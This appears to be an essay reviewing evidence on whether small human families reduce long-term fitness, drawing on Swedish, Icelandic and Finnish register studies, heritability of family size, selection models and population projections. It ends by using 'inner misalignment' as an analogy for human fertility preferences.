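In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested whether small families leave fewer descendants. They started with about 14,000 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. They also knew the social class of each person's parents and how many children those parents had, so they could compare large and small families over four generations, from those parents to their great-grandchildren.

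Small families brought clear social advantages. People from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, which would put their average at about the 37th percentile of the small-family group. They were also much less likely to go to university and had lower incomes. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the parents' class, the mother's age and several other factors. They were largest in well-off families, perhaps because the state paid for every child's basic schooling and only well-off parents could buy more.

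The advantages persisted among the children and grandchildren of the people born in Uppsala, but weakened with each generation. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the Uppsala generation, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

The advantages of coming from a small family did not lead to more descendants. Children from the largest families were somewhat more likely to die young, but in the next two generations, people descended from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

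Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness from the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have. They weighted that number by relatedness, which is one half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. A grandchild who could expect two more children added half a point. People from families of seven or more scored slightly higher than people from families of one or two. So parents of seven not only had many more children than parents of two, but those children also did at least as well at leaving descendants.

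Among the people born in Uppsala, those who had more children also had more grandchildren. The number of grandchildren rose in roughly a straight line, as did estimated fitness, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. If there were an ideal middling family size, the number of grandchildren would have levelled off or fallen among those with the most children. The Uppsala group had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

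People from well-off homes had fewer great-grandchildren by 2009, but this result could be misleading. The difference arose mainly because each generation in these families had its children a year or so later, so more of their great-grandchildren had yet to be born. When every generation is smaller than the last, having children earlier gives a lineage no lasting advantage and only makes it shrink sooner.

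These results are strong evidence against the adaptive account, at least for twentieth-century Sweden, and they match what Kaplan's account predicts. The comparison is between people in the same population, so it measures relative reproductive success.

### The cost of a sibling in Iceland

*Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used a national genealogy to study 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. Each additional sibling was associated with a lifespan about nine months shorter and 0.07 fewer children. This seems at first to count against the idea that small families leave fewer descendants.

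That is a cost to each child. To find out whether it made large families a mistake for the parents, we can multiply Lynch's averages by the number of children in the family:

| Children in the family | Average number each of them had | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| 11 | 2.18 | 24.0 |

The extra births easily outweigh the reduction in how many children each sibling has. If each additional sibling lowers that number by 0.07, Lynch's overall figure, parents with *n* children would have about *n* × (2.71 − 0.07(*n* − 1)) grandchildren. An eleventh child would have about 2.0 children, and its ten siblings would have 0.7 fewer between them, a net gain of 1.3 grandchildren. The number of grandchildren peaks at about 20 children, more than almost any woman could bear.

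Even the figure of 0.07 is uncertain. If parents who lost a child had another to replace it, early deaths would cause large families, and the figure would exaggerate the harm that siblings do. Lynch doubts that this explains the result, partly because accounting for the gaps between births did not weaken the resemblance between siblings. The figure could also understate the harm, because the genealogy has no information about wealth, and richer parents may have had more children and also fed them better.

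Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed the families of 437 Finnish women born between 1709 and 1815. More births kept bringing more grandchildren in landowning families, but in landless families the gain tailed off beyond about seven births, close to the average for all the women. Poor parents could reach a point where more births added few grandchildren, but that point was far above two births.

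Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found much the same across pre-industrial populations. Children in large families were often more likely to die, especially when births came close together, but only one study found that the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat smaller families. The reviewers suggest that extra siblings did little harm because children worked from an early age, grandparents and other relatives helped, and many deaths came from infections and famines that better care could not have prevented.

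Siblings did compete where families passed on land or animals. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if their families relied on inherited land. Siblings made little difference in families that had received land through government redistribution. But parents with property to divide usually favoured one heir and kept the others in case the heir died, rather than having fewer children. This gives little support to the idea that today's parents are following an old and successful strategy of having only two or three children.

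### Wealth, relatives and rare disasters

Researchers can't move babies between human families at random, as Lack did with chicks, so hidden differences between parents could bias all of this evidence. Goodman and colleagues allowed for social class, but parents within a class still differ in health, income and help from relatives. If the parents with the most advantages had the most children, the straight line would overstate how many descendants a typical couple would gain from having a large family. But the hidden harm from extra births would have to be very large to reverse the result. A couple who have four children instead of two still leave more grandchildren unless the extra births halve the average number of children that each child later has.

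The Swedish measure also leaves out help to relatives. Some childless people may make up for having no children by helping their siblings raise more, but this cannot work for a whole population in which the siblings have small families too.

The adaptive account is hardest to rule out if the benefits of having fewer children appear only rarely. In 1999 James Boone and Karen Kessler argued that families who put their resources into status instead of more children leave fewer descendants in ordinary times. But in a famine or epidemic, they argued, high-status families get food and shelter first, so the population may afterwards descend mainly from them. Data from four generations of peace and plenty in Sweden could not test this idea.

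A simple calculation shows how large the advantage would have to be. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and couples in one have three surviving children while couples in the richer one have two. After four generations, or about a century, the first lineage is about five times as large. If 15 per cent of its members survive the disaster, about 76 per cent of the richer lineage must survive to match their number. If couples in the first lineage had four children instead of three, it would be 16 times as large. The richer lineage would then end up smaller even if all its members survived, provided that more than about 6 per cent of the other lineage did.

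Iceland lost about a quarter of its people to smallpox in 1707–1709 and another quarter after the Laki eruption of 1783. Lynch found that people had more children after such shocks and that siblings' lives were less alike, which he takes to mean that what parents provided made less difference. This evidence against the crisis argument is indirect, and it is weak because he could not compare rich families with poor ones.

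A more serious difficulty is that Boone and Kessler's mechanism requires the richer lineage to stay rich until disaster comes. In Sweden, the effect of family size on education had nearly disappeared among the grandchildren of the people born in Uppsala. The mechanism might have helped shape our desire for status in a past when wealth lasted longer and disasters came more often, but it is unlikely to offset the difference between how many children people have today and how many they could have.

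### Are parents counting costs or copying?

The Swedish results count against the adaptive account, but they do not show whether people have few children because of the cost of raising them or because other people have few. Field studies have tried to separate the two explanations. In rural Ethiopia, Mace and her colleagues found little sign that friends and relatives influenced the decision to start using contraception, although religion did. Another Ethiopian study found more contraceptive use among people with private land to pass on, which suggests they were concerned about dividing it. In Bangladesh, researchers found that inheritable wealth mattered and cultural influence did not, but they measured cultural influence loosely, by such things as listening to the radio. In 22 Polish villages, the number of children a woman had was as closely associated with the village's overall level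 of education as with her own social position. Mace thinks both causes may well contribute.

Itao's 2026 study explains the two patterns of falling birth rates with a cost model in which parents try to maximise their children's total economic output. Schooling costs money and takes up years in which a child could work, but makes the remaining years more productive. When lives are short, parents do best by having as many children as they can support and not schooling them. Above a certain life expectancy, schooling suddenly becomes worthwhile, and parents have fewer children as they pay for more of it. Parents who wanted only to have as many children as possible would never pay for schooling.

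The model accounts well for countries such as Sweden and Italy, which followed the older pattern and then changed to the newer one. Iran and Kenya followed the newer pattern as soon as their birth rates began to fall. Itao suggests that such countries may have adopted schools and economic institutions, or a preference for educating fewer children, from countries where birth rates were already low, so copying may be part of this explanation too. The fit with national averages shows that a concern for children's economic success could produce the transition. But Itao assumed that concern, partly because of the Swedish results, so the model is not independent evidence that parents have it.

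## Checking whether selection is already raising fertility

People with larger families leave more descendants than people who stop at one or two children, so their genes are becoming more common. If children from large families also tend to want large families, whatever makes people want them should spread, and birth rates should eventually recover. On this view, low fertility is a temporary effect of new conditions, and selection has not yet had time to respond to them.

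### The argument for a rebound

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher reported that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. He argued that genes would produce this kind of halving, because a woman gets half of her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother. If daughters had simply copied the size of their mothers' families, the figure for grandmothers would have been about 0.04 (0.21 × 0.21).

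Fisher put the *heritability* of family size at 0.4. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. But a religion or social class that a family keeps for generations could also make family sizes similar across generations, much as genes would. The broader term *intergenerational transmission* covers any tendency of children from large families to have large families, whether through genes or upbringing.

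It is surprising that family size is heritable at all. According to Fisher's theorem, which *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* applies to birth rates, selection uses up genetic differences in fitness. A genetic variant that reliably led to more children should have spread to everyone long ago. The economists Collins and Page argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that the demographic transition changed what family size depends on. Once people could choose how many children to have, differences in temperament or in the wish for children began to matter. Danish twin studies support this, with heritability among women close to zero before the transition and reaching 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

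Collins and Page built this idea into a population projection. In its own projections, the United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with a rule that moves fertility towards the size of family in which the average child grows up, and they set heritability at 0.3.

| Projection | UN method | With heritable fertility |
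|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | about 800 million |

The projections start from UN figures published in 2017. By 2024, world fertility had already fallen to about 2.2, the level that Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. This suggests that other forces have been much stronger than selection so far. It does not refute the idea that selection favours larger families, because the UN also expected a slower fall.

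### How large the effect could be

Animal breeders use a simple rule to predict how quickly a trait will change. For family size, the rule is:

change per generation = heritability × (variance ÷ mean)

The fraction in brackets is the difference between how many children the average woman has and how many there are in the average child's family. If one woman has no children and another has four, the women average two children, but every child grows up in a family with four children. The variance is 4 and the mean is 2, so the fraction is 4/2 = 2, the difference between the two averages.

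In a country where women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance that is also 1.6, the average child comes from a family of 2.6 children, one more than the average woman has. If heritability is 0.2, a fifth of that difference passes to the next generation, which will have 1.8 children on average if nothing else changes. Fertility would reach replacement level after two and a half generations, or about 75 years.

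The result depends heavily on how much family sizes vary. Collins and Page assume a distribution in which the variance always equals the mean, so the difference is always one child and fertility keeps rising at the same pace. Family sizes in real populations can vary much less. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) gives figures for 31 schoolteachers in a small Polish town in 1978, who had 2.65 children on average with a variance of only 0.72. With the same heritability of 0.2, selection would add about 0.05 children per generation. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how a strong norm of having two or three children leaves little variation in family size for selection to act on.

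Even a gain of 0.2 is small beside recent falls. Singapore's fertility rate dropped by 0.1 in 2025 alone, half of what selection would add in a generation. In the United States, Briley, Harden and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genotype × Cohort Interaction on Completed Fertility and Age at First Birth*, found that the average number of children fell from about 3 for people born in 1920 to about 1.5 for those born in 1970, although a few of the youngest may have had more children later. That is a fall of about 0.9 per 30-year generation, more than four times the gain in the example. Selection could have been raising fertility throughout that period without anyone noticing it in the national average.

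### Whether the same genes will keep mattering

The projection also assumes that heritability stays constant. Briley and colleagues tested this with 933 pairs of American twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in family size than fraternal twins, genes are probably part of the reason.

Among people born from 1936 to 1955, the correlation in number of children was 0.48 for identical twins and 0.21 for fraternal twins, which implies a large genetic influence. For those born from 1956 to 1970, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.17. Among people born from 1920 to 1935, identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, and the researchers found no genetic influence. That group had only 52 pairs of identical twins, so its result is very uncertain.

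Briley and colleagues think that genes mattered more once social rules about marriage and children loosened, because people could then follow their own inclinations. In their account, some people adopted the new norm of small families early and others held out. Genetic influence on age at first birth also rose, but it disappeared in the youngest group. Genetic influence on the number of children could fade too if nearly everyone accepted the new norm, but it had not faded among people born up to 1970.

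Evidence from other countries on the link between parents' and children's family sizes is mixed. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social background, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Vogl (2016) found the opposite trend in 40 developing countries, where daughters' family sizes came to resemble their mothers' more closely late in the transition to low fertility.

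Another problem is that different genes may affect fertility in different places. Tropf, Lee and colleagues, in *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations*, studied 35,062 people from six Western countries. They tested whether people who were not close relatives, but who shared slightly more of the common genetic variants, also had more similar numbers of children. When they pooled all the samples, common variants accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in number of children. When they used a model that allowed genetic effects to differ between populations, the figure rose to about 13 per cent, of which 12 points were specific to a population and 1 was shared.

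Both figures are below most twin estimates, which *The Biodemography of Fertility* puts at 24 to 43 per cent. The method misses rare variants, which explains part of the gap. If 13 per cent were the right heritability, the example country would gain 0.13 children per generation instead of 0.2.

The small genetic overlap between countries is a more serious problem for long projections. Variants associated with large families in Sweden today seem to have little effect on family size in Estonia or Australia. If Sweden changes as much over the next century as it now differs from those countries, the variants that selection has been favouring in Sweden may stop affecting family size, and selection would have to start again with different ones.

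However, Tropf and colleagues expected such a change between older and younger generations and did not find one. Their earlier preprint, *Mega-analysis of 31,396 individuals from 6 countries uncovers strong gene-environment interaction*, had reported one. It also reported heritability of 22 per cent within a population and generation, and 4 per cent overall. In the published analysis, they found that the effects of genes on number of children differed between populations, but they detected no difference between people born before and after the shift to later parenthood. So far, then, these effects seem to vary more by place than by generation, which gives the rebound argument some support.

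### Which traits go with more children

Researchers can also look directly for traits whose associated genes are becoming more common. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 *polygenic scores* for each of 409,629 British people of European descent. Each score adds up many genetic variants, weighted by how strongly they are associated with a trait such as height or years of schooling. The researchers then compared people's scores with how many children they had relative to others born in the same year.

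Of the 33 scores, 23 had a clear association with number of children. People with higher scores for educational attainment, cognitive ability or height had slightly fewer children. People with higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression, smoking or body weight had slightly more. The largest associations would shift the average score by about 0.03 standard deviations in a generation, which would put the average person at about the 51st percentile of the previous generation instead of the 50th.

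These are shifts in scores, which capture only part of the genetic influence on a trait. The trait itself may move the other way if schools or healthcare change. Everyone in the sample was born before 1970. The volunteers were not typical of Britain, and correcting for this raised the estimates by 48 per cent on average. Among women who became mothers relatively late, many of the associations were reversed. The researchers think it is probably too early to tell whether this selection will have an important effect on the population.

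Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation. Someone who can earn more can afford more children but also gives up more income by taking time to raise them, and the second effect seems to be stronger among people with low incomes. Differences in education account for about a quarter of the typical association. They doubt that the scores instead reflect how much people want children, because in their model a stronger wish for children has a larger effect on fertility among people with high earning power, whereas the associations were weaker among people with higher incomes and more education. So the selection they measured is not good evidence that a desire for children is spreading.

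### When large families are not enough

Even if parents pass on an inclination to have many children, the population can still shrink indefinitely if too many children of large families choose small families, as Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*.

A simplified version of their model counts only women and divides them into two types. High-type women have 1.3 daughters each and low-type women have 0.7. One in ten daughters of low-type women is high-type. Suppose that 60 per cent of the daughters of high-type women are also high-type, and that the population starts with 1,000 women of each type.

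The high-type women have 1,300 daughters, of whom 780 stay high-type. The low-type women have 700 daughters, of whom 70 become high-type. The next generation contains 850 high-type women and 1,150 low-type women. The share of high-type women keeps falling until it settles at 35 per cent, and each generation is then 0.91 times the size of the one before. If 90 per cent of high-type daughters stay high-type, the share settles at 81 per cent instead, and each generation is then 1.19 times the size of the one before. With these family sizes, the population grows in the long run only if more than about 72 per cent of high-type daughters stay high-type.

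Family resemblance is strong even in the shrinking version. For each extra daughter a woman has, her daughters each have 0.5 more on average, over twice the resemblance that Fisher found between mothers and daughters. So we can't conclude from resemblance alone that a population will grow. But selection could still raise fertility somewhat. If only a tenth of women were high-type at the start, the average would rise from 0.76 daughters to 0.91, which is still below replacement level.

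Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that the high type will keep having large families. They examined surveys from 48 mostly poor or middle-income countries that account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. In 46 of them, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. In India, the same was true in all 16 groups of women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s, among both religious and non-religious women.

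This is good evidence that fertility can fall in high-fertility groups, but weaker evidence that all of them will fall below replacement level. Most of the 48 countries were still going through the transition, and the rebound argument is about what happens afterwards.

#### New ways of living

In a model by the demographer Martin Kolk and two colleagues, people inherit a preference for a small or a large family from their parents, but they can adopt a way of life only if they have seen someone live it. At the start, most people would prefer a small family but know nobody who has one. Once a few people have small families, others quickly copy them and births fall. People who still prefer large families then have more children, who inherit that preference, and births recover. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* explains that the recovery is only partial if some children's preferences differ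 from their parents'. In either case, births stay low only if new ways of life that discourage having children keep appearing.

New influences that lower fertility may well keep appearing. Collins and Page mention virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people spend time together. But they argue that the largest changes may be over in rich countries, where few children die, people have almost complete control over births, and women work nearly as often as men. To lower fertility further, a new influence would have to discourage people who had kept having children despite those changes.

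#### The Amish and the Haredim

A few religious groups easily meet the condition for growth. The Amish, a rural Protestant group in North America, grew from about 180,000 people in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. Amish women have around six children, about three of them daughters, and about 85 per cent of young people stay. Each mother therefore has roughly 2.5 daughters who remain Amish, and the group would still grow if half of its children left. Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) women in Israel have about 6.5 children, down from about 7.5 in the early 2000s.

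If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number 300 million in about 190 years. To do that, they would have to keep having families as large as they do now and retain as many of their young people, even as they ran out of cheap farmland and probably took up other work. Their growth is also mainly evidence about a religion. As the religion grows, genes that are common among the Amish become more common in the wider population, including many that don't affect how many children people want.

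### Could the ability to have children decline?

The rebound argument concerns how many children people choose to have. Henneberg and Rühli think small families may also be lowering *fecundity*, the biological ability to have children. When couples had as many children as they could, a mutation that made conception harder led to fewer births. Now that most couples want only one or two, those who conceive slowly may have as many children as those who conceive easily. Fertility treatment also lets some people pass on variants that would once have left them childless.

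They put the share of couples who were infertile or childless at about 5 per cent before industrialisation and more than 10 per cent now. They project that inherited infertility will affect 35 per cent of couples early in the next century and everyone by about 2300. But they acknowledge that the evidence is equivocal, and the comparison mixes different measures. Many couples also now start trying for a baby later in life, which lowers their chances of conceiving without any genetic change.

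The projection is not credible. It assumes ten relevant genes, each with a mutation rate of one in 100,000. Even if selection stopped completely and one faulty copy were enough to make a person infertile, 15 generations of mutations would add less than one percentage point to the share of infertile couples. Selection would not stop completely, because people who cannot have any children would still not pass on their genes. Relaxed selection may slowly reduce fecundity, but this argument does not show that it will do so fast enough to cancel a rebound within a few centuries.

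### What a correction would show

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked which humans would come to dominate if selection continued under modern conditions. The most obvious candidates are people who strongly want many children. Selection can act on that desire if it is heritable, and Collins and Page cite American research that found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. People who dislike contraception or hold to a religion that encourages large families might also become more common.

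None of these people needs to care about fitness. A mother who wants eight children wants to have them and bring them up. She might be just as happy if some were adopted, and her husband might be no more interested than other men in donating sperm. Wanting a large family is therefore still a proxy for fitness. It is a better proxy than wanting sex, because contraception doesn't separate it from having children. But a later change could, such as artificial companions that satisfied the desire to look after a child.

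One reply is that selection would still have succeeded, because it favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, regardless of why people have eight children. If the descendants of today's population had about as many children as their circumstances allowed, small families would no longer be an example of people failing to maximise their fitness.

The reply is right about outcomes. A full correction would remove the loss of fitness for as long as conditions stayed the same, and small families would then reflect a delay of some generations. But people would still be pursuing something other than fitness, which is the gap in motives that the term "inner misalignment" describes. The correction also wouldn't change what anyone alive today wants. People who prefer small families would gradually make up a smaller share of the population because they left fewer descendants.
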